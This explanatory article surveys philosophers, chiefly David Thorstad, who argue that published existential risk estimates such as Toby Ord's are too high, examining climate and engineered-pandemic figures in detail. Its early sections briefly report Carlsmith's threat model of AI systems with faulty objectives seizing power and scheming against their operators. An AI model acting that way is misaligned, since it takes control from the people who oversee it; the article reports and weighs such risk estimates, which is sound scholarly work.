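# Philosophers at effective altruist institutes who argued that existential risk estimates are too high

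## What are existential risk estimates, and which philosophers questioned them?

An existential risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to humanity's ruin within a stated period, such as the chance that a pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) system ends human history before 2100. Researchers have published estimates for single dangers and for all dangers combined. In the best-known estimate of the total, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Estimates of that size have influenced people's careers and the use of a great deal of charitable money. From 2022 on, several philosophers with ties to institutes that depended on some of that money argued that the estimates, or the arguments behind them, are flawed.

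### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord lists three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A war that killed two billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be one even if nobody died. "Existential risk" can mean either a danger that could cause such a catastrophe or the probability that one occurs.

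Nobody can calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from past cases, because humanity has had none. Most published estimates are credences, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 70% in rain tomorrow would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Another person with the same evidence can have a credence of 40%.

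Small credences matter because of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 people is worth ten lives in expectation. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a danger can be a top priority even if it will almost certainly never happen. The size of a small probability therefore matters a great deal. Most people would call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 "tiny", but the second is two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) lower and reduces the expected deaths to 80,000.

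Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members routinely do this kind of arithmetic. Many also accept longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists count the eight billion people alive today and everyone who would never live if humanity ended now. This makes the stakes vastly larger, so the probability matters much more. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute in philosophy and economics that effective altruist donors largely funded, employed academics to work on such questions.

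### The published figures

Ord's list is the usual starting point because it covers so much. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. The closest was an informal survey that the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, ran in 2008 among people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, which Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* gives as "nearly 1 in 5". For AI alone, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has the most carefully laid-out estimate. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

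| Estimator | Danger | Outcome and period | Probability | How the estimator got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | All dangers | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 6 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | AI that does not share human aims | same | 1 in 10 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | same | 1 in 30 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Unforeseen human-caused dangers | same | 1 in 30 | Personal judgment |
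| Ord | Other human-caused dangers, such as dystopia or nanotechnology | same | 1 in 50 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Climate change | same | 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Nuclear war | same | 1 in 1,000 | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Natural pandemics | same | 1 in 10,000 | Personal judgment |
| 2008 Oxford survey | All dangers | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% | Informal survey |
| Carlsmith | AI systems that seek power | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | about 5%, then over 10% from May 2022 | Multiplied premises, later revised upward |

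The rows cover different outcomes. Survey respondents in 2008 were asked about extinction, while Ord's category also includes collapse and dystopia. Even sympathetic summaries conflate the two. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that Ord has advised, described Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as humanity's chance of "being extinguished this century" on the page for its interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

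Carlsmith's estimate covers a period that ends sooner than Ord's and only one route to disaster, in which AI systems with faulty objectives take power that nobody meant them to have. Aird pointed out that Ord never said exactly which failures his AI estimate includes. It might cover only systems that scheme against their operators, or also systems that obey a malicious owner or destabilize nuclear deterrence as a side effect. Carlsmith's original 5% and Ord's 10% could therefore reflect similar or rather different views of AI.

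AI contributes ten percentage points to Ord's total, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers a little over three each, and the "other" category two. Climate change and nuclear war contribute a tenth of a point each, so proving that climate change poses no existential risk would still leave the total at about 1 in 6. Nearly all of the total comes from technologies that do not yet exist in the feared form and from dangers that nobody has thought of.

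Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as objective or precise. He meant them only to show "the right order of magnitude", and said each could easily be three times higher or lower. A commenter under Aird's post suggested that the factor of three may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten, since the halfway point between powers on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean that the figure Ord would settle on after more thought lies between 1 in 316 and 1 in 3,160. Aird found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject and suspected that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of study. Aird admired the book and raised this doubt in 2020, so the movement's critics were not the first to question the precision of the numbers.

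Aird also admitted moving his own estimates well toward Ord's after learning what they were, because Ord is clever and had thought about the matter for far longer. This is reasonable, but if later estimators do the same, their agreement with Ord adds little evidence that he is right. Aird noted that estimates could match because of anchoring, the pull of the first number a person hears, as easily as because they are accurate.

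Carlsmith instead split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the credences. With invented numbers, six premises at 60% each yield a risk of just under 5%, and six at 70% yield almost 12%, so a reader who finds every premise slightly more plausible ends up with more than double the risk. Critics can say which premise looks wrong, which they can't do with a single overall judgment. But the inputs are still one person's credences, as Carlsmith acknowledged. He called the estimate "highly-unstable" and said the premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. He published numbers anyway because he thought they were better than phrases like "significant risk" for finding out where people disagree.

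### The critics

David Thorstad has taken this criticism furthest. He took his doctorate at Harvard, arrived in Oxford in 2020 and was a research fellow at GPI when he began to publish his doubts. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) wrote that he accepts or leans toward most of the philosophy that usually leads people to worry about existential risk, which is unusual among opponents of effective altruism. He is sympathetic to consequentialism (what makes an act right is its outcome), totalism (a population's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare) and even fanaticism (a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain). He therefore can't dismiss the case for prioritizing existential risk by rejecting those principles, which is presumably why so much of his criticism is about the probabilities.

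Thorstad argues that some existential risk estimates lack supporting evidence and that some are too high. These claims need separate defenses, because an unsupported estimate could still be right by luck, or even too low. He clearly believes that estimates are too high for many risks. When he announced his blog, he wrote that current levels of existential risk are substantially lower than many leading effective altruists think. He also told a commenter that, as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he had assigned AI a much lower probability than Carlsmith did.

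Thorstad is more reserved in his academic papers, where he leaves out his own probabilities. He explained in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he does not think he has given adequate grounds for any particular figure, and that referees would rightly make him remove the numbers. He prefers to call the arguments for a hypothesis inconclusive and let readers decide how improbable that makes it. The papers therefore contain no table of estimates to compare with Ord's, and they give readers little basis for judging how much lower the risk is.

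Thorstad still takes small probabilities of extinction seriously. Replying to a reader of his 2023 update, he wrote that even a 1% chance of literal extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own. By the arithmetic above, 1% comes to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. He added that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk should include pushing the estimate a fair bit below 1%. Even a correction as large as cutting Ord's estimate from 1 in 6 to 1 in 20 would change almost nothing about what a person with Thorstad's values ought to do, so his argument requires the estimates to be too high by orders of magnitude.

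The blog series "Exaggerating the risks" is where he has tried to show this, one danger at a time:

- Late 2022: Thorstad starts a blog under the name *Ineffective Altruism*. Readers took the title as more hostile than he had meant it, and he soon changed it to *Reflective Altruism*. "Exaggerating the risks" is among the first series.
- Late 2022 to early 2023: parts 2 to 5 deal with climate change. Part 2 is about Ord's estimate, and the rest go through crop failure, heat stress, sea level, tipping points and runaway warming.
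- Spring 2023: parts 6 to 8 turn to Carlsmith's report. In May, with part 8 still to come, Thorstad writes that he does not want to give AI as much room as it has taken up in recent effective altruist discussions.
- Autumn 2023: he leaves Oxford to become an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. He keeps a tie to GPI, and the notes to a later podcast interview, Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, list him as a senior research affiliate there.
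- 2023 to 2024: parts 9 to 17, the longest run, deal with biological risks. Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* dates from 29 December 2023. Later parts take up the arguments of William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, and the claim that language models could help people to make biological weapons.
- 2025 onward: the series returns to AI, this time to forecasts. By 1 January 2026 it had reached part 20, on the predicted dates in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

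Thorstad's return to AI was a change of plan. In another *Blog update*, from December 2024, he called a series of posts on AI the natural continuation but doubted that he would write one, because his papers already covered most of what he felt comfortable speculating about (Thorstad 2024). He was considering a history of false alarms instead, such as overestimates of the danger from self-replicating nanobots.

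Three other philosophers, usually mentioned alongside him, make narrower claims. J. Dmitri Gallow, who writes on decision theory, has examined instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as power. He finds that if we know nothing about what an agent wants, much less of the thesis follows than its defenders need. Christian Tarsney, formerly of GPI, grants that the thesis has some truth but doubts that it allows anyone to predict much about a system whose goals are unknown, except perhaps one already within reach of overwhelming power. Adam Bales, also of GPI, has criticized a different step in the case for AI risk, the argument that a sufficiently advanced AI would have to act as though it were maximizing expected value because other agents could exploit it otherwise.

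All three write about particular arguments for fearing AI, and have not covered the other risks on Ord's list, such as climate change and pandemics. A reader could accept everything they say, though not everything in "Exaggerating the risks", and still put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 on other grounds, for instance because companies might directly train systems to pursue power-hungry goals.

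## Is the published estimate for climate change too high?

Climate change contributes a tenth of a percentage point to Ord's total, yet Thorstad began his series with it. He explained why in a forum exchange with Ramiro, a reader of the blog. Climate risks are "among the most empirically tractable risks", he wrote, and the figure people often cite for them "seems much too high". Scientists have studied warming, crop yields and the limits of the human body for decades, while they have little data for checking forecasts about engineered viruses or future AI systems. If the climate estimate is wrong, readers have some reason to look harder at the others.

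### How Ord reached 1 in 1,000

In *The Precipice*, Ord considers the ways warming could permanently end civilization and sets nearly all of them aside. The most extreme is a runaway greenhouse effect. Warmer air holds more water vapor, the vapor traps heat, the heat evaporates more water, and in the worst case the loop continues until the oceans boil away. Ord accepts research suggesting that human emissions alone can't start this. A milder version, the moist greenhouse effect, stops before the oceans boil but could be just as deadly. One simulation produced it, though with a drastically simplified Earth, and Ord leaves the question open.

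Ord then considered heat stress. Above a certain combination of heat and humidity, people can no longer cool themselves by sweating, and they die if they stay outdoors. He found that even with 20°C of warming, far beyond any mainstream projection for this century, many coasts and some highlands would never cross that threshold. He didn't think the loss of habitable land would be fatal either, because most of the world's land would stay above water even if the seas rose by hundreds of meters, and some regions would get more rain while others dried out. He expected warming on that scale to be an unparalleled tragedy, with mass migration and perhaps starvation, but he thought civilization could continue.

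That leaves the moist greenhouse effect, a possible collapse of ecosystems, and mechanisms nobody has identified. Ord had some evidence against unidentified mechanisms. About 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by roughly 5°C, to about 14°C above the pre-industrial level, without a mass extinction. But present warming could be a hundred times faster, so he considered this weak evidence. He concluded that the direct risk appears very small but can't yet be excluded. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment of how much risk remains, not a calculation from this evidence.

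Part 2 of Thorstad's series criticizes that last step. A danger that nobody can exclude might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a billion. Thorstad made the point more generally in a later post on biological risks. He wrote that effective altruists stress how enormous the number of future people could be, but don't equally stress how small a probability can be. A probability could be 1 in 100,000, or it could be 1 in 10 billion or far less, and someone who chooses the higher figure needs an argument for it. This is a fair criticism of Ord's number, but it isn't a reason to think that the true risk is lower.

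Ramiro defended the estimate, writing that Ord was "basically updating from the prior for human extinction" rather than running a complex scenario analysis. A prior is the probability one starts with before looking at the particular case. The problem is that this prior is so low. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord argues from the fossil record that the extinction risk from all natural causes together can't exceed 0.1% per century. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change alone equals that ceiling. An estimate that high has to rest on what is new about human-caused warming, chiefly its speed, and Ord had little evidence about that.

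### A much lower estimate from inside the movement

Thorstad needed evidence about the climate itself to argue that the estimate is too high, and not just poorly supported. In his later climate posts, he drew on *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a book-length study by another effective altruist, first released in 2022. The study splits the problem into three parts: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming will follow, and how much harm that warming will do.

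The study's outlook on emissions is fairly optimistic. For years, many climate researchers treated RCP8.5, the worst of their standard scenarios, as what would happen without new policies. Halstead judged that cheap clean technology and stronger policy had made a medium-low scenario, RCP4.5, the most likely. The supply of fossil fuels also limits emissions. Estimates of how much carbon people could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, although some researchers had assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remain in fossil fuels.

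Scientists have narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. Current policy once seemed to imply warming of about 4°C above pre-industrial levels, but Halstead put the most likely figure at 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. The estimated chance of 6°C had fallen from above 10% to well below 1%. If people burned all the recoverable fossil fuel, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C, but Halstead found it hard to construct a plausible story in which they do.

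The central projection has barely changed since. In November 2025 Climate Action Tracker, a research consortium, projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and the United Nations Environment Programme's annual Emissions Gap Report projected 2.8°C. Halstead had cited the US Inflation Reduction Act as a sign that climate policy would keep strengthening, but Congress cut back much of it in July 2025.

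To estimate the harm, Halstead first looked for any direct route to extinction. Models suggest that a runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was about 415 when he wrote, and burning all the recoverable fossil fuel could not raise it that far. The planet has also been more than 17°C warmer several times without losing all life. Hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, but they did before then. Halstead has to explain the difference by features peculiar to the earlier world, so the full geological record is less reassuring than the last 145 million years alone.

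Halstead then considered food and incomes. Climate change will damage harvests, but studies that allow for better farming project that the average person will eat more than today even at 4°C. Economic models that add up the harm sector by sector put the damage from 4°C at around 5% of world output, in a century when income per person may grow by several hundred percent. Models that infer the effect of temperature on the whole economy from past data sometimes put it at 25%. Halstead trusts the sector-by-sector models more, but admits that they omit tipping points and any slowing of economic growth. The worst tipping point he lists is the breakup of cloud cover, which in some simulations happens once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million and adds 8°C to the 5°C already reached. He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die in that world.

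He used all this to build several models of the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change, and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time from any of them.

Halstead models indirect risk separately, and his main concern there is war between great powers. The most plausible chain he found runs from failed harvests to civil conflict, and then to war between states. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak government. It is hard to see how climate change would drive a war between the United States and China or Russia, and somewhat easier for India and Pakistan. Halstead's best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe by such indirect routes is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he says he struggles to get above 1 in 1,000. He warns that there is essentially no literature on many of the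 inputs and that numbers like these can anchor readers on a bad model.

The two figures of 1 in 100,000 add up to 1 in 50,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is fifty times higher, well beyond the factor of three he allowed for error. But Halstead's more pessimistic assumptions about indirect risk also give about 1 in 1,000. Someone who takes Halstead's study as the best evidence available should think Ord's estimate is probably much too high, but not absurd.

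Halstead calls the longtermist view correct, wrote the climate study as part of the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and thinks the risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war are much higher than most people recognize. So a general distaste for the idea of existential risk can't explain his low figure for climate change, and effective altruists had sharply corrected one of their own best-known estimates before Thorstad wrote about it. A less flattering reading is that a low climate risk suits people who would rather fund other causes, and Halstead does conclude that an additional dollar or hour does more good elsewhere, largely because the other problems get so little attention. But he also helped set up a climate fund that has moved millions of dollars, which counts against the idea that he wanted to dismiss the subject.

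Ramiro also worried that readers might take the series as the final word if it only compared Ord with Halstead, even though there is a "thriving literature" on worst-case climate scenarios, much of it outside effective altruism.

### Can anyone put a ceiling on the indirect risk?

The best-known paper in that literature appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that scientists have neglected the bad-to-worst cases and give four reasons to fear a global catastrophe:

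- Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as international conflict or the spread of disease.
- Many smaller stresses could pile up until systems fail together, as banks did in 2007 and 2008.
- A hotter world could prevent recovery from some other blow, such as a nuclear war.

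They object partly to the method, because most studies examine one hazard at a time, while real hazards can compound. A cyclone can knock out the power grid, for example, and a heat wave can then kill people who have no cooling. Such combinations could also make food shortages much worse. The paper cites a study of the four biggest maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Average food consumption could still rise, as Halstead claims, but a higher average wouldn't prevent shortages in a bad year, which could arrive while governments are already dealing with a war or a financial crash.

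The two sides are closer on the physics than their tone suggests. Kemp and colleagues give 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100 for the path the world was on, and Halstead's 2.7°C is well within that range. They worry more than he does about unlikely but extreme warming, and cite an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. The two sides also interpret the cloud simulations differently. Kemp and colleagues write that carbon dioxide could approach the critical level by the end of the century, whereas Halstead can hardly find a plausible scenario in which it reaches that level. Current projections support Halstead on this point. Some of Kemp and colleagues' most striking numbers assume high emissions. The forecast that two billion people will live in extreme heat by around 2070, up from 30 million, comes from a medium-high emissions scenario that also assumes strong population growth.

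The harder objection, made by critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a model without war, mass migration or state failure can't be used to estimate how likely those things are, however well it handles crops and flooding. Low damage estimates may therefore result from these omissions. In the same thread as Ramiro and Thorstad, a reader called Noah listed topics that Halstead had not drawn together, including simultaneous harvest failures, melting ice sheets and weakening carbon sinks. Halstead does discuss war, so the objection applies fully only to the economic models. But he mostly follows one chain of causes at a time, while the critics worry about several happening at once.

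Defenders of the low figure answer that a cascade needs an initial disruption, and that if warming disrupts food supplies and economic output only modestly, it is unclear why it would topple governments that have survived price shocks of similar size. Halstead adds that larger direct harms normally bring larger indirect ones, so anyone who counts indirect harms for climate change must count them for pandemics too. This is a good argument about which risks to prioritize, but a weaker one about the size of the climate risk, because the critics doubt that the initial disruption will be modest.

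The critics also have little direct evidence for collapse. Kemp and colleagues say that popular science books have come closest to studying how warming could cause human extinction or global catastrophe, and they name two, including Mark Lynas's *Our Final Warning*. In *A review of Our Final Warning*, Halstead objects that Lynas misread a key study of American farming. The researchers asked what would happen if the drought of the 1930s came back in a warmer climate. They did not find that warming would bring the drought back, or that 4°C would wipe out the country's entire harvest of maize, soy and wheat.

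Kemp and colleagues give no probability of extinction or collapse. They treat climate damage as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which nobody knows the probabilities or even the full range of outcomes, and conclude that this calls for precaution. If they are right, Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is much less reliable than it looks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is no more reliable, because he had no better way to measure a cascade.

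Suppose that all of the existential risk from climate change comes from warming of 4°C or more, and that there is a 5% chance of such warming. Ord's figure then implies a 1 in 50 chance that this warming would end in permanent ruin, while Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk implies a 1 in 5,000 chance. No experiment or historical record can decide between those two numbers, and someone who thinks global trade and politics are fragile might find Ord's reasonable.

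In his reply to Ramiro, Thorstad welcomed the publication of *Climate Endgame* and said he was "quite concerned about worst cases", though he thought outright extinction very unlikely even in those cases. Almost everyone in the dispute could agree with that. But Ord's category also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Halstead concedes that survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war would have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate, and that extreme warming would make their recovery much harder.

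## Is there good evidence for a 1-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics?

An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have altered or built, whether it escapes from a laboratory or somebody releases it on purpose. Ord puts the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 30, more than thirty times his figure for climate change. Both sides of the climate dispute could consult Halstead's study, but there is no public study of engineered pandemics as thorough as his, partly because there has never been one on that scale and partly because some specialists won't describe the worst dangers openly.

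Thorstad wrote nine posts on the subject in his series. He wrote that he had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat was, so he began, in parts 9 to 11, with a dozen reasons why people in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is high. In later parts he asked whether the best-known arguments for a high estimate overcome those doubts. Leading effective altruists had put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. Near the start of part 13 Thorstad called those estimates "a bit too high", and near the end he called 1 in 30 "astoundingly high". He gave no figure of his own there. If his arguments succeed, most show that 1 in 30 is unsupported, but only some show that it is too high.

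### What history can tell us

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilization there faltered and then recovered. Ord concludes that humanity would probably get through a plague with a similar death rate even if it were global. He also accepts that the fossil record is strong evidence against a high extinction risk from natural disease. Thorstad agrees and adds that disease has wiped out only one mammal species that we know of, a rat on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. There were actually two, both rats native to the island. *Death by hyperdisease* (2008) reports genetic evidence that black rats from a ship brought a pathogen that killed off both species in less than a decade. But the correction hardly affects the argument about humans, because both species lived only on one small island, while eight billion people live across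 every continent.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list three Native American peoples that lost 86%, 95% and 98% of their members to European diseases. They still think disease is unlikely to cause human extinction, because a pathogen would have to reach remote communities and overcome both rare genetic resistance and every countermeasure. But they worry about engineered pathogens because natural selection tends to work against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious, and a human designer wouldn't face the same pressure. If they are right, even a long record of natural disease is a poor guide to the risk from engineered disease.

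Thorstad also wrote that nobody believes 10,000 random repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. In the comments under the forum's copy of the post, Steven Byrnes called this very misleading, because COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected and people fear pandemics that are much more lethal. Byrnes argued that one should instead imagine 10,000 draws from all possible natural pandemics, and ask how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90%, and what would happen next. Byrnes is right about the comparison, but he said he didn't know the answers. Vasco Grilo, who had copied the post to the forum, agreed that those were the questions to ask, and took Thorstad's point to be that Ord hadn't addressed them.

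Thorstad also cites public health as a reason for doubt. By one estimate he cites, simple measures without drugs or vaccines cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and a vaccine followed during the pandemic. This is good evidence about diseases like COVID-19, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat extinction risk differently. They assume that much better health systems would prevent a fifth of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would plan around medicine. The 1% is only an assumption, but the reason for it is sensible.

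The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program, with 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Ord reports those numbers and describes the program's stockpiles and fatal accidents. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how badly the program fell short, which is a serious omission. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the Soviets never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. But armies want weapons they can aim and control, so failing by military standards doesn't show that a program couldn't cause a global catastrophe. Byrnes added that a program with the science of 1985 is quite different from one with the science of 2024, and that one in 2085 would be different again.

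### Where in Ord's chapter does the number come from?

Part 13 goes through Ord's discussion of pandemics in *The Precipice* and asks of each passage whether it supports the estimate.

Ord first describes how fast biology is advancing, with the cost of reading a genome falling by a factor of 10,000 in little more than a decade. He then discusses gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it, and lists escapes from laboratories. He concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu "or worse". Thorstad accepts most of the facts. But he argues that the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people, came nowhere near ending civilization, so all of the existential risk has to come from the "or worse" cases, and Ord doesn't say how much worse they would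 be or how likely they are. Thorstad also cites a thousand-page assessment of this research for the US government, in which the largest modeled death toll is 80 million, about 1% of the people now alive. The assessment doesn't discuss extinction, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it covered the kind of research that laboratories were already doing.

Ord concedes that there is no evidence of any government trying to make a pathogen that threatens all of humanity, but suggests that the logic of deterrence could lead a superpower or a rogue state to try. Thorstad replies, persuasively, that nuclear weapons already give governments a far more targeted deterrent, and that a claim this large needs more than one sentence of argument.

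The argument that probably matters most to Ord is that as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier, more people can use it, and it becomes more likely that one of them wants to do terrible harm. If, for illustration, one person in a hundred million would kill everyone given the chance, about 80 such people are alive today, and humanity's safety depends on none of them ever having the means. Thorstad replies that Ord never shows that cheap biotechnology will provide those means. Ord ends the passage by asking what happens once the people who could create a global pandemic include a murderous cult, and Thorstad objects that a question is not an argument. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real bioterrorist to use an imperfect strain and crude delivery, and to kill far fewer people than in the popular scenarios.

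Byrnes objected here too, because Ord's estimate covers about a century and do-it-yourself biology could be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Even if that were certain, Byrnes argued, there would be no empirical support for it today. Grilo answered that present evidence can still help. For example, one could check how laboratory accidents have changed as sequencing became cheaper and project the trend forward. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so the net effect isn't obvious. Grilo expected the risk to rise but still found Ord's 3% "very ad hoc and opaque".

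The last part of Ord's discussion is about weak governance. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has a tiny staff. Thorstad agrees with most of this part. But weak governance makes a danger worse only if the danger exists, so this part can't support a particular estimate, such as 1 in 30.

As Thorstad presents it, nothing in Ord's chapter supports an estimate of 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. A reader who trusts Ord's judgment may still give the number some weight. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions and poor preparation but had also sped up the development of vaccines, so the news since the book was mixed.

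### Did Aum Shinrikyo want to kill everyone?

When writers on this subject give an example of a group that would deliberately start a pandemic, they usually pick Aum Shinrikyo. This Japanese cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Ord writes that the cult "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity". Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it wanted biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction".

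Thorstad rejects Ord's claim that the cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone, and says the research is so clear that he finds it hard to understand why Ord repeats it. In a separate series about how effective altruists handle evidence, he explained that Aum meant to kill unbelievers, while its own members would survive the apocalypse and rebuild their communities, then Japan, then the world. Scholars of terrorism similarly say that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. JWS, one of Thorstad's sharper critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, granted that his challenge to this example succeeded.

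It matters less for the estimate than for the standard of scholarship. A cult that tried to kill everyone else with a contagious disease might well kill its own members too. Even if the plan worked, killing nearly all of humanity to found a permanent cult state would arguably be an existential catastrophe, since the term covers more than extinction.

Besides Aum, Millett and Snyder-Beattie name the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued in writing for human extinction, and a group called R.I.S.E., which wanted to kill most people in order to protect nature. So the motive exists, though it is very rare, but these groups have lacked the ability. Aum had several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology, but its attempt to make a biological weapon failed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* argues that terrorists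 could do existential harm, but only if several rare circumstances coincided.

### The estimates that someone calculated

Part 12 of the series discusses the estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods and, unusually, showed their calculations.

The first estimate came from the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

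For the second estimate, they started with the US government assessment's figure of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American gain-of-function research would cause a global pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, so the risk comes to between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

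The third method uses a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the size of an event makes it rarer by the same factor. In data on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, that factor is about three, or 10 to the power 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000 to the power −0.5, or about 14 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that humanity would die out after losing five billion people, and got 1.4 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. For biological warfare, they used an exponent of 0.41 and a new war every two years, and got about 1 in 20,000.

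Thorstad objects first that many of these estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, so the movement's own literature doesn't support 1 in 30. His second objection is that even the low estimates have little credible support. This is easy to confirm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the result of the second method is directly proportional to it. The power law method extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties, most of them injuries, to one with five billion deaths. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far, and there is no particular reason to expect a self-spreading disease to follow a curve fitted partly to poison gas attacks.

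The first objection needs qualifying, because the survey's 2% is close to Ord's figure and only the other two methods give a much lower risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also chose low assumptions on purpose, to show that preventing extinction is worth the money even if the risk is tiny. They warn that their historical models omit what they regard as the main source of future risk, the spread of the ability to make advanced weapons. Their figures are therefore not upper limits on the risk, and Ord could accept all of them and say that his own estimate mostly reflects the risk they left out.

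Their method can still be used to work out what one has to believe to reach 1 in 30. If a pandemic that killed five billion people had a 10% chance of ending humanity, there would have to be a 1 in 3 chance of such a pandemic within the century. If half of such pandemics led to extinction or permanent collapse, the required chance would be 1 in 15. Accidents and misuse in present-day research can't plausibly create that much risk. At the low end of the second method's estimate, the total would fall short of 1 in 30 even if every resulting pandemic were an existential catastrophe. At the high end, about one in 24 of them would have to be. Most of Ord's estimate therefore has to come from future weapons and people willing to use them.

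Snyder-Beattie later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him. He told them that defense against pandemics is feasible and could be surprisingly cheap, at least for measures that buy time.

### What do the experts think?

Thorstad wrote that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim. A commenter, ClimateDoc, checked the evidence in part 10 and found two papers with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. Thorstad then asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to back him up, and said he took his claim about experts to be uncontroversial.

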